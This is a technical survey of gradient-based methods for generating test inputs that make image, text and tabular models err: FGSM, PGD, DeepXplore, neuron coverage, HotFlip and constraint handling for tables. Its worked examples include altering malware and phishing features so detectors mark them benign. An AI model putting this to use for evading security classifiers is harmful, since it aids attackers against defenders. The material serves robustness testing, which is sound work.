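# Gradient-based test input generation for text and tabular models

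## How gradient-based test generation works

Gradient-based test generation methods find inputs on which a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. A tester starts from a real example, called the seed input, and uses calculus to work out which changes to it would raise the model's error fastest. The tester then runs the model on the changed example, called a test input, to see whether it answers incorrectly. Researchers developed these methods mainly for image classifiers in the mid-2010s. Images suit this approach because a pixel is a number, and almost any small change to that number leaves a valid picture.

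Generating tests from gradients is harder for text and tables than for images, because no word lies exactly halfway between "good" and "bad", and the columns of a loan record have to be consistent with one another. Most techniques for text and tables adapt the image method, so this section describes the image method first.

Gradient-based test generation is white-box testing, meaning the tester has the model's weights and can compute gradients through them, whereas a black-box tester sees only the model's outputs.

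### The input gradient

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, developers take an example $x$ with a known right answer $y$ and compute a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network with weights $\theta$ answers badly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights measures how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. Training nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times, while the examples stay fixed.

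Test generation keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the input. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, measures how fast the loss changes as each input value increases. Software computes it with the same backward pass that training uses, and one pass takes little compute. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that training VGG-16, an image classifier, takes up to seven days on one graphics card, while computing a prediction and a gradient for one image takes about 120 milliseconds.

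To illustrate one step, suppose an image has three pixels with brightness values $x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6)$ on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple model computes the score $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$ and classifies the image as "seven" if the score is above zero and "three" otherwise. Here $s = 1.0 - 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.4$, so the model classifies the image as "seven"; suppose this is correct. The logistic function turns the score into a probability of 0.60 for "seven", and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.51. The input gradient is $-(1 - 0.60) \cdot (2, -3, 1) = (-0.80, 1.20, -0.40)$, so darkening the first or third pixel or brightening the second would raise the loss.

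The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, keeps only the signs of these entries and moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the new image is $(0.4, 0.5, 0.5)$. Its score is $0.8 - 1.5 + 0.5 = -0.2$, and the model now classifies it as "three". Of the eight ways to move each of the three pixels up or down by 0.1, only this one takes the score below zero, so a tester who added random noise would usually have missed it.

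A gradient step changes a model's score more than random noise does, because random changes to the pixels mostly cancel one another out, and the difference grows with the size of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, a sign step of size $\varepsilon$ changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With $m = 0.5$ and a barely visible $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the score changes by 0.015 for three pixels and by 3.9 for the 784 pixels of a small digit image.

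An adversarial example is a changed input that the model gets wrong even though the right answer has not changed. Researchers call an algorithm that searches for such inputs an attack, even when they use it for testing. In the 2014 experiments, on networks that are now long out of date, one FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ made a shallow classifier misclassify 99.9% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

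### From one step to projected gradient descent

One long step trusts the gradient at the seed too far, since in a real network the gradient changes from point to point. The usual remedy is to take several short steps, recompute the gradient each time, and pull the input back whenever it has strayed too far from the seed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), as

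$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where $S$ is the set of changes the tester allows, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves a point that has left the allowed region around the seed to the nearest point inside it. If $S$ allows each pixel to change by at most $\varepsilon$, projection is just clipping. In the three-pixel image with $\alpha = 0.04$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first pixel goes from 0.50 to 0.46, 0.42 and then 0.38, and the projection sets it back to 0.40. A second clip keeps every value in the legal range, which for an ordinary 8-bit image is 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

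Such a search can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no other method that uses only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a simple box as the allowed region, so the result may not hold for other kinds of input.

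They also gave an early measure of how much white-box access helps a tester. Their most resistant networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest white-box attacks, and above 95% and 64% under weaker black-box attacks. A tester without gradients would therefore have judged the same networks more robust.

### Measuring the size of a change

A limit of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel is one way to define a small change. Three measures of size, called norms, are common. L0 counts the features that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature. The norms can rank the same changes differently. Each change below lowers the score of the three-pixel image by exactly 0.6, and each is the smallest possible by one of the norms.

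| Change to the three pixels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.10, +0.10, −0.10) | 3 | 0.173 | 0.10 |
| (−0.086, +0.129, −0.043) | 3 | 0.160 | 0.129 |
| (0, +0.20, 0) | 1 | 0.200 | 0.20 |

The first row is the FGSM step. FGSM is designed for the L-infinity distance and moves every pixel by an amount fixed in advance, without looking for the smallest change that would fool the model. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, points out that this design favours speed over closeness to the seed. PGD limits the size of the change and looks for the worst error within that limit, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack adds the size of the change to a term for the model's error and minimises the sum to find a small change that still fools the model.

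### Deciding what counts as a failure

A test needs an oracle, which is a rule for telling correct outputs from wrong ones. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the lack of an automatic oracle as a bottleneck for test automation in general. The problem is acute for generated inputs because, unlike photographs in a test set that people have labeled, they come without labels.

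For images, the limit on the size of the change serves as the test oracle. If the change is small enough, the picture still shows the same thing, so the seed's label still holds and any other answer is a failure. Goodfellow and colleagues made a strict version of this argument. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to answer differently when every pixel has changed by less than that. Their own MNIST tests allowed much larger changes, up to a quarter of the range. They justified this by a judgement specific to MNIST, that its digits are nearly pure black and white and people could still read them.

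The price is that such an oracle covers only the near neighbourhood of the seeds. A car's camera has to cope with dusk and dirt, and these change pixels by a lot. (Other oracles, including some that need no label, come later.)

### DeepXplore

To get past this limit, Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore, which they presented as the first white-box system for testing deep networks systematically. It takes several networks trained separately for the same job and searches for an input on which they disagree, using the disagreement as its oracle. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is wrong, and nobody has to label the image. Software engineers call this differential testing and had already used it on C compilers and PDF viewers.

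The search starts from an unlabelled seed that all the networks put in the same class $c$. DeepXplore picks one network $j$ at random and changes the input so as to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. The sum keeps the other networks predicting $c$, and the second term pushes network $j$ away from it. The last term, $f_n(x)$, is the output of a neuron (one computing unit of a network) that no earlier test had activated, meaning that its output had never exceeded a chosen threshold. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative weights of the terms. Since every term is differentiable, the program can follow the gradient of the whole expression, and it saves the input once network $j$ predicts a different class from the others.

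The neuron term is meant to increase what Pei and colleagues called neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. They modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test suite runs. Code coverage is not useful for networks because ten random inputs ran all the code of every network Pei and colleagues tried, but activated fewer than 34% of the neurons at an activation threshold of 0.75.

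Each step must also follow rules that keep the input realistic. For images, one rule allows only uniform brightening or darkening, in the direction of the average gradient. Others allow a single rectangle that blocks part of the view, or many tiny dark patches, like dirt on a lens. These changes are visible but don't alter which way the road bends. In the best-known case, a driving network correctly turned left on one image but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

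DeepXplore's early tests on malware detectors are especially relevant to text and tabular models because those detectors take a row of features as input. The PDF detectors took 135 counts and properties of a file. DeepXplore rounded the gradient to whole numbers for discrete features and applied per-feature limits from earlier work on evading PDF classifiers. In one malicious sample, it raised the size feature from 1 to 34 and the count of actions from 0 to 21, and the classifiers marked the result as benign. The Android detectors took 545,333 yes-or-no features of an app. DeepXplore could change only features of the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. It could only switch these features from 0 to 1, because removing a permission might stop the app from working, while adding one would not.

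| Data | Allowed change | Disagreements found per network, from 2,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Uniform brightness | 827 to 1,968 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | Uniform brightness | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Driving video | Uniform brightness | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| PDF files | Rounded gradients, limits per feature | 789 to 1,253 |
| Android apps | Manifest features, 0 to 1 only | 2,000 for each network |

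DeepXplore (2017) was tested on fifteen networks that were small by later standards. On a laptop, it took about a second to find each input on which the networks disagreed. Its rules kept the malware features valid because those features were simple. Rounding a count to the nearest whole number usually gives an acceptable value, and adding a permission conflicts with nothing. Rounding fails when a feature is a word or one of several mutually exclusive categories.

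Differential testing cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share, and it struggles when the networks are nearly identical. DeepXplore found no disagreement in 1,000 iterations between two digit classifiers whose training data differed by a single image. The number of disagreements can also exceed the number of separate faults. Pei and colleagues warned that slight variations on one image can produce many disagreements with the same cause.

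### Doubts about neuron coverage

Later work built on neuron coverage more than on any other part of DeepXplore. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen successor measures up to 2024. Pei and colleagues reported that DeepXplore's tests activated on average 34.4% more neurons than random tests and 33.2% more than adversarial images. Turning on the coverage term also made the generated digits more varied, but the search found fewer disagreements (776 with the term and 871 without it in one run).

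High coverage can be easy to get. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100%, and reports that faults remained to be found even after full coverage. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold, which is a problem for a measure of thoroughness. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to coverage probably came from the adversarial search that ran alongside it. That would explain why, in studies cited by *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), coverage rose with the number of failures when the test set included adversarial inputs, but had no significant link to failures on natural ones.

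Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a coverage-raising term to PGD and to Carlini and Wagner's attack, and generated 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with finding defects in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. The images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) found that coverage-guided methods usually make larger and more visible changes than gradient attacks. They compared images changed this much to program inputs that violate the program's preconditions.

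Newer coverage measures have not settled the matter. Neural Coverage, a leading 2023 measure, uses the spread of neuron outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showed that it can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100; two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lower it to 62.5. On language models, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, found that inputs which cause errors add only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. They did find coverage useful as a rough gauge of how varied a test suite is, and that seems about as much as it should be relied on for. The gradient search, which works without the coverage term, is the part that carries over to other kinds of data.

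### How words and table records become numbers

Gradient-based methods work on numbers, so text has to be converted first. A language model splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens of thousands of entries. A token's position in the vocabulary is only a label, so entries 5,000 and 5,001 need not be close in meaning. The model therefore looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of often several hundred values learned in training.

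The embedding lookup can be written as a multiplication. Each token has a one-hot encoding, a vector as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's position and zeros elsewhere. In a vocabulary of four words (film, was, good, dull), "good" is $(0, 0, 1, 0)$. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings picks out the third row. Every later step is continuous, so each embedding in the sentence has an input gradient. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes each token in a way that depends on the tokens around it, so changing one word can change the gradients at all the others.

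Table records take fewer steps than text to convert into model input. Suppose a loan model takes age, income and housing, and an applicant is 42, earns 38,000 and rents. Developers usually scale numeric columns to a common range, here 0 to 1. If ages run from 18 to 90 and incomes from 0 to 200,000, the scaled values are 0.33 and 0.19. Housing, with the options own, rent and mortgage, becomes the one-hot vector $(0, 1, 0)$. The model therefore receives $(0.33, 0.19, 0, 1, 0)$.

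The input gradient has an entry for each of these five numbers, computed the same way for income as for each of the three housing entries. A sign step of 0.05 changes income by 10,000 and age by 3.6 years, which a lender may or may not consider small. The same step can turn the housing entries into $(0.05, 0.95, 0.05)$, which does not represent any housing category.

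## Why the image method fails on words and table columns

The image method depends on four premises:

1. A small step along the input gradient raises the score that the tester wants to raise.
2. The point at the end of the step is an input, meaning that some real picture, text or record has exactly that encoding.
3. The input could occur in practice.
4. The right answer for it is still the seed's right answer.

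Photographs meet all four premises so easily that papers on images rarely state them, but words and table columns can violate every one.

### Text

A tester can compute a text model's gradient with respect to each token's embedding, but can edit only the tokens, which are discrete. According to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), this means that there is no gradient with respect to the tokens themselves and that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences.

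Suppose a vocabulary has only four words, each with an embedding of two values instead of the usual several hundred: film (−0.8, 0.2), was (−0.5, −0.7), good (0.6, 0.5) and dull (0.6, −0.1). A classifier correctly labels "film was good" as positive, and its loss rises when the first value of "good" goes up and the second goes down. A sign step of 0.1 moves "good" to (0.7, 0.4). This raises the loss, but no word has that embedding, so no sentence can produce it. No sentence can produce any of the points between "good" and "dull" either.

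Rounding to the nearest word can undo the step or change the meaning of the sentence. The new point is 0.14 away from "good" and 0.51 away from "dull", so rounding returns "good", as it does for every step size below 0.3. Above 0.3, the nearest word is "dull", and the test input becomes "film was dull". If the classifier then outputs "negative", it is correct, and the tester has found no error.

Real embeddings behave similarly when the steps are small. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took one PGD step on the embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from 2024, limiting the change to an L2 size of 0.1. They then replaced each shifted embedding with the token whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to it, a measure of direction that equals 1 for a perfect match. This recovered every original token across six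 tasks, from spotting anger in tweets to writing headlines. The original token's similarity was at least 0.07 higher than the runner-up's in every case.

In a separate test, though, shifting the embeddings with PGD cut the average score of a model fine-tuned on the six tasks in turn from 53.15 to 32.34 out of 100. A search in embedding space can therefore greatly lower a model's score using inputs that nobody could type. Liu and colleagues used such steps to train models, not to generate test inputs, and a long enough step would have changed some tokens.

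Longer searches have some success. *SemAttack* (2022) optimises the embeddings over many iterations, then picks the closest word for each token from a list of related candidates. Most tokens stay the same, but the few that change can be enough to cause a wrong prediction. Without such a list, the results are poor. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) criticises an earlier method for producing incoherent text by replacing every token with the nearest neighbour of its shifted embedding.

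The gaps between words also make it less certain that a step along the gradient will raise the loss. The gradient at "good" describes the loss only near "good", and swapping in another word is a much larger step. PGD avoids this problem for images by taking short steps, but a tester can't do the same with text because each step has to end on a word. The gradient therefore only estimates how a swap will change the loss, and the tester has to run the model on the new sentence to find the actual change.

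A string of valid tokens may still be text that nobody would write. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) gave an early demonstration by applying FGSM directly to a short description of a motorcycle. The classifier's answer changed from "Means of Transportation" to "Company", but the new text was unreadable. Changing only the few characters with the largest gradients still produced visibly unnatural text.

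Fluent text can still fail as a test if its meaning has changed, and closeness in embedding space does little to prevent this. Models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where standard embedding models place "hot" and "cold" close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) introduced a correction that pushes known antonyms apart and pulls known synonyms together, but it requires lists of both.

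A limit on the size of a change can serve as the oracle for images but not for text, where replacing one word in a hundred can reverse the right answer. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) lists two obstacles to using the image formulation: text is discrete, and a limit is hard to define. It notes that the second matters especially for text because language is so sensitive to small changes. Human readers have to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

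### A loan record

Tables at least have some columns where a gradient step can end on a legal value. Suppose a loan record has four columns. The amount is 12,000. The term is 36 months, and the lender offers only 36 or 60. Home status is one-hot encoded in the order rent, own, mortgage, and this applicant rents, so the model's input for that column is (1, 0, 0). The instalment, ignoring interest, is the amount divided by the term, or 333.33.

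A tester follows the model's gradient without building these rules into the search. The amount stays at 12,000, but the term becomes 41, the home status becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) and the instalment becomes 350, so the new record breaks four rules.

| Column | New value | Rule it breaks | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 41 | The term is 36 or 60 | Structure |
| Home status | (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) | Each entry is 0 or 1 | Structure |
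| Home status | (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) | Exactly one entry is 1 | Structure |
| Instalment | 350 | Instalment = amount / term, here 12,000 / 41 = 292.68 | Relation |

The last column follows *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025). A structure constraint is a rule about one feature, such as its type, range or valid encoding. Home status counts as one feature, although it takes up three entries. A relation constraint links several features of a record. A vector that breaks a structure constraint does not encode a record, whereas one that breaks only a relation constraint looks like a record but could not occur.

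Checking types and ranges would not have caught the 41-month term, since 41 is a whole number between 36 and 60. Rounding to a whole number is safe for plain counts, such as those in DeepXplore's PDF features, but here the tester needs the list of permitted values. Rounding to the nearest permitted value restores 36 months and "rent", just as rounding restored "good". The instalment stays at 350, which matches neither permitted term, since 12,000 repaid over 36 months is 333.33 a month and over 60 months is 200. If the tester then recomputes the instalment from the other two columns, an operation known as repair, the result is the seed record, and the search has produced no new test input.

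Larger steps don't easily solve the problem, because the columns have different scales. A change of 5 is 0.04% of this amount and 14% of this term. Rescaling every column to run from 0 to 1 doesn't fully solve it either. If amounts range from 1,000 to 41,000, a step of 0.05 changes the amount by 2,000 and the term by 1.2 months. But the only legal change to the term, from 36 to 60, is a step of 1, and going from rent to own changes two entries by 1 each. An L-infinity limit of 0.05 therefore rules out any legal change to the term or home status, while a limit of 1 lets the amount take any value in its range. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that this mixture of scales and types made the standard attacks used in earlier work less successful.

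Some columns, such as date of birth or blood group, should not change at all. In their systematic review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) call the rules that protect these features mutability constraints. Testers usually enforce them by masking, which sets the change in those columns to zero. The four-column loan record has no such feature, but a real lender's table usually would. Masking is easy, but it leaves fewer columns to search and may exclude the ones to which the model responds most strongly.

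Columns computed from others cause a less visible problem, because they can reverse the effect of a step. Suppose the model's risk score goes up by 0.02 for each extra month of term and by 0.01 for each extra unit of instalment. Both gradient entries are positive, so a tester who wants a higher score would lengthen the term. But each entry measures the effect of changing one column while the others stay fixed, and a longer term also means a smaller instalment. Going from 36 to 60 months adds 0.48 to the score through the term and subtracts 1.33 through the instalment, so the score falls by 0.85.

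Altering an input can also change the right answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of switching an applicant's employment status from "employed" to "unemployed". This is the smallest possible change by the L0 measure, but the lender would have good reason to reject the new application. The right answer is also harder to check than it is for an image, because nobody can tell from an altered loan record whether the borrower would have repaid.

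### Feature space and problem space

In many tables, unlike the loan record, software computes the columns from a more complicated object, such as a web page or a program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2019) calls the set of such objects the problem space and the set of a model's input vectors the feature space. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into a vector $x = \varphi(z)$. Gradient search produces a new vector $x'$, and the tester needs a real object $z'$ for which $\varphi(z') = x'$.

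There may be no real input that matches the changed feature vector, or there may be many. Even if one exists, the gradient may not help to find it. The gradient runs from the model's loss back to the feature vector, but usually no further, because the code that computes the features parses files and counts things, and these operations usually have no gradient. The tester knows that a lower link count would raise the loss, but not which line of the page to edit. An edit can also change features that the tester didn't mean to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. These problems are much smaller for images, because the model takes the pixels themselves as input.

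Ben-Tov and colleagues illustrate the gap with a detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. One feature records whether a page uses the "mailto" function. An unrestricted attack might set this feature to 0.5, which breaks a structure constraint because the value must be 0 or 1. The attack might also produce a page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other websites, which is impossible even though each percentage is valid on its own.

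Feature-space constraints encode knowledge of the problem space, so they are only as good as that knowledge. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) notes that structure constraints are available from the feature engineering. Relation constraints are hard to write down, so some methods extract them from data instead. Missing constraints let impossible records through, and a constraint that held in the data only by chance excludes records that could occur.

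Some tabular models have no useful gradient either. CatBoost uses decision trees, whose output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold, then jumps. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) therefore had to leave out Carlini and Wagner's attack when they tested a CatBoost network intrusion detector in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. They used image attacks that need only the model's outputs, and their results show that avoiding gradients does not solve the other problems.

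One of these attacks, HopSkipJump, changed 81.8% of the model's predictions on 1,000 records, but it put values as high as 247,739 into one-hot entries that must be 0 or 1. When the researchers rounded the whole-number feature after the search and kept only the largest entry of each category, the attack changed 42.9% of the predictions. They then discounted both results according to how far the attack had moved the records and how many encoding rules the records broke, which left the 42.9% unchanged and cut the 81.8% to 0.12%. The 0.12% depends on their penalty formula, so it is not a count of valid records, but most of the apparent failures came from records that could not exist.

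Invalid records can also make a model look more robust than it is. Silva and colleagues combined their measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the model scored 73 when they used the unmodified image attacks and discounted the invalid results, but only 13 when they used attacks that respected the column rules.

### Adapting the image method

Researchers have mostly responded by modifying the image method. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues still described enforcing constraints in attacks designed for computer vision as challenging. Four of them helped conduct the 2025 systematic review, which searched four databases, followed up citations and found 53 studies containing a total of 61 attacks on tabular models.

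Thirteen of the 19 gradient-based attacks in the review adapt methods designed for images, including PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. They usually add a projection step, which moves a point to a nearby one that satisfies the rules, or a penalty term in the loss that grows as a point violates a rule. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude from this that small changes to existing attacks "might be enough in many situations", although these changes add complexity and computation. They also say that categorical features and complicated relations between columns often need specialised approaches.

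The count of 13 is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it may seem, because it shows where researchers started, not whether their final inputs were valid. Other figures in the review cover all 53 studies, not only the gradient-based ones, and suggest that many adaptations were partial. Structure constraints appear in 38 studies, mutability constraints in 33 and relation constraints in 28, but only 13 studies deal with all three. In 34 studies, the attack's objective still relies on the norms used for images.

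Only six of the 53 studies consider whether the right answer stays the same after the input is altered. According to the review, Kireev and colleagues argue that it need not, because an attack on a tabular model is a real threat whenever the attacker gets what they want with a feasible record, even if the correct label has changed. That is reasonable for a bank estimating how much an attacker could take from it. It does not help a tester looking for wrong answers, because if the altered application deserves to be rejected, the model is right to reject it.

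## Using the gradient to rank word and category swaps

Testers can avoid rounding by searching only over real tokens and categories. They use the gradient to predict how the loss would change if one token or category replaced another, make the most promising replacement, and repeat the process from the new input. The prediction can be wrong because the gradient is only reliable for small changes, and a replacement may be a large one.

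### The swap estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced this method for text classifiers. Let $e$ be the embedding of the current token, $e'$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $e$. If the loss rose and fell in straight lines, the replacement would change it by exactly $g \cdot (e' - e)$. A real loss curves, so this is a first-order approximation:

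$$L(e') - L(e) \approx g \cdot (e' - e)$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give $g$ at every position in the text. Scoring a replacement then takes a single dot product. A 20-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million possible single swaps, and without the estimate a tester would have to run the model on each one to find the best.

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the estimate for one-hot encodings, where it is the gradient entry for the new token minus the entry for the old one. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses the embedding form above. Both forms give the same number, because multiplying the embedding table by $g$ produces the one-hot gradient. Suppose that, in the four-word vocabulary from the last section, the gradient at "good" in "film was good" is $(0.5, -1)$. The one-hot entry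 for "good" is then −0.20, and the other words score as follows.

| Replacement for "good" | One-hot gradient entry | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| was | 0.45 | +0.65 |
| dull | 0.40 | +0.60 |
| film | −0.60 | −0.40 |

The top-ranked swap gives "film was was", which is ungrammatical, and the second gives "film was dull", which changes the correct answer. The estimate ranks swaps only by their effect on the loss, so the tester has to rule out unsuitable ones separately.

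Categories in a table work the same way. If the gradient entries for rent, own and mortgage are 0.2, 0.9 and −0.1, changing rent to own should raise the loss by 0.7, and changing rent to mortgage should lower it by 0.3. Each swap replaces one valid encoding with another, such as (1, 0, 0) with (0, 1, 0), so it never produces an invalid mixture of categories.

The estimate can also score an edit that changes several entries at once. HotFlip treats inserting a character as a series of replacements, since every later character in the word moves one place to the right, and adds up their estimates. It then divides the sum by the length of the combined change, so that long edits don't rank higher just because they change more characters. A tester could add up the estimates for linked columns in the same way. For the longer loan term in the last section, the sum would include the effect of the lower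 instalment and so correctly predict a lower risk score.

### Why the largest prediction is the least reliable

Suppose the current embedding is $e = (1, 0)$, the gradient is again $g = (0.5, -1)$, and the tester wants to raise the loss. There are two candidates, one nearby at $(0.8, -0.2)$ and one far away at $(-1, -2)$. Their predicted gains are

$$0.5 \times (-0.2) + (-1) \times (-0.2) = 0.1$$

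$$0.5 \times (-2) + (-1) \times (-2) = 1.0$$

Both candidates lie in the same direction from $e$, so the far one scores ten times as much only because it is ten times as far away.

As the jump gets longer, the possible error grows faster than the predicted change in loss. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ for each unit of distance, the estimate for a jump of length $d$ can be wrong by up to $Md^2/2$. The squared distances are 0.08 for the near swap and 8 for the far one, so with $M = 1$ the errors can reach 0.04 and 4. The near swap must therefore raise the loss by between 0.06 and 0.14, while the far swap could lower it by as much as 3 or raise it by as much as 5. For example, if the loss curves slightly downwards, so that going $t$ times as far as the near candidate changes it by $0.1t - 0.02t^2$, the near swap raises the loss by 0.08 and the far one lowers it by 1.0. The tester can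 check both swaps with two forward passes.

Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021) proved a related result in *Oops I Took A Gradient*. They used the swap estimate to speed up random sampling from models of discrete data. Per step, their sampler is at least roughly a fraction $c = e^{-MD^2/2}$ as efficient as one that computes the effect of every swap exactly, where $D$ is the longest jump allowed. For one simple physical model, a grid of interacting yes-or-no variables, $M$ is at most 0.8 and flipping one variable is a jump of length 1, so $c$ is at least 0.67. If the sampler could flip four variables at once, $D$ would be 2 and the guarantee would fall to 0.20.

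For this reason, a search can consider only nearby tokens at each step. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searched for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a language model fails to repeat when asked. It favoured tokens that made the model uncertain about what to write next. From a starting token, it estimated this uncertainty for only the 32 nearest tokens in embedding space, ran the model on the eight with the highest estimates and continued from the one with the highest measured uncertainty. On ten language models from 2023 and 2024, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it selected were glitch tokens, compared with 554 for the better of two earlier methods.

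When Wu and colleagues widened the neighbourhood, the search generally found fewer glitch tokens, and they concluded that the estimate had become less accurate. That fits the theory, but the result could also be explained by earlier work's finding that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space. A search that stays close to the last glitch token it found would then do well even if the estimate were just as accurate farther away.

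### From one swap to a search

A typical search repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient and score every permitted swap.
2. Keep the $k$ swaps with the highest scores.
3. Run the model on each of the $k$ changed inputs.
4. Make the swap that raises the actual loss most, if any of them raises it.

A coordinate-wise search applies these steps to one position at a time, picking the best token there while the other tokens stay fixed. The best token at one position depends on the other tokens, so the search usually goes through the text several times.

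Always taking the best single swap can miss a pair of swaps that work only together. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partly changed texts at each step and extending all of them. HotFlip's beam search needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes, where $b$ is the number of texts kept and $r$ is the number of changes. Running the model on every possible swap would take on the order of $brLV$ forward passes for a text of $L$ characters and an alphabet of $V$. With ten texts, five changes, 100 characters and an alphabet of 70, HotFlip needs about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, compared with about 350,000 forward passes for trying every swap.

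HotFlip skips the third step. It adds up the estimated gains along each path, recomputing the gradient after every change, rather than comparing the actual losses of shortlisted candidates. Most of the later methods below do run the model on their shortlists.

### HotFlip's experiments

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a 2010s classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. They let the search change at most 10% of an article's characters, and only if the changed word was not in the vocabulary, so that readers would take it for a typing error. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an item about Soweto's 100th birthday switched the classifier's label from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95% confidence).

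The search made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the articles, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. When they required only 50% confidence, the search changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. To check that people could still read the altered articles, they had crowd workers classify 600 articles, half of them altered. Median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean articles and 85.71% on the altered ones, so the seed's label was a reasonable oracle for small spelling changes.

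The researchers then trained new classifiers on altered articles and attacked them with HotFlip's character replacements.

| Altered examples used in training | Error on clean articles | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Gradient noise added to the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip replacements | 7.65% | 69.32% |

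Training on real altered texts made the classifier more robust than training on shifted embeddings that match no text. The comparison favours HotFlip, because only its classifier had trained on the kind of change the attack used. Even so, the attack succeeded against it more than two-thirds of the time.

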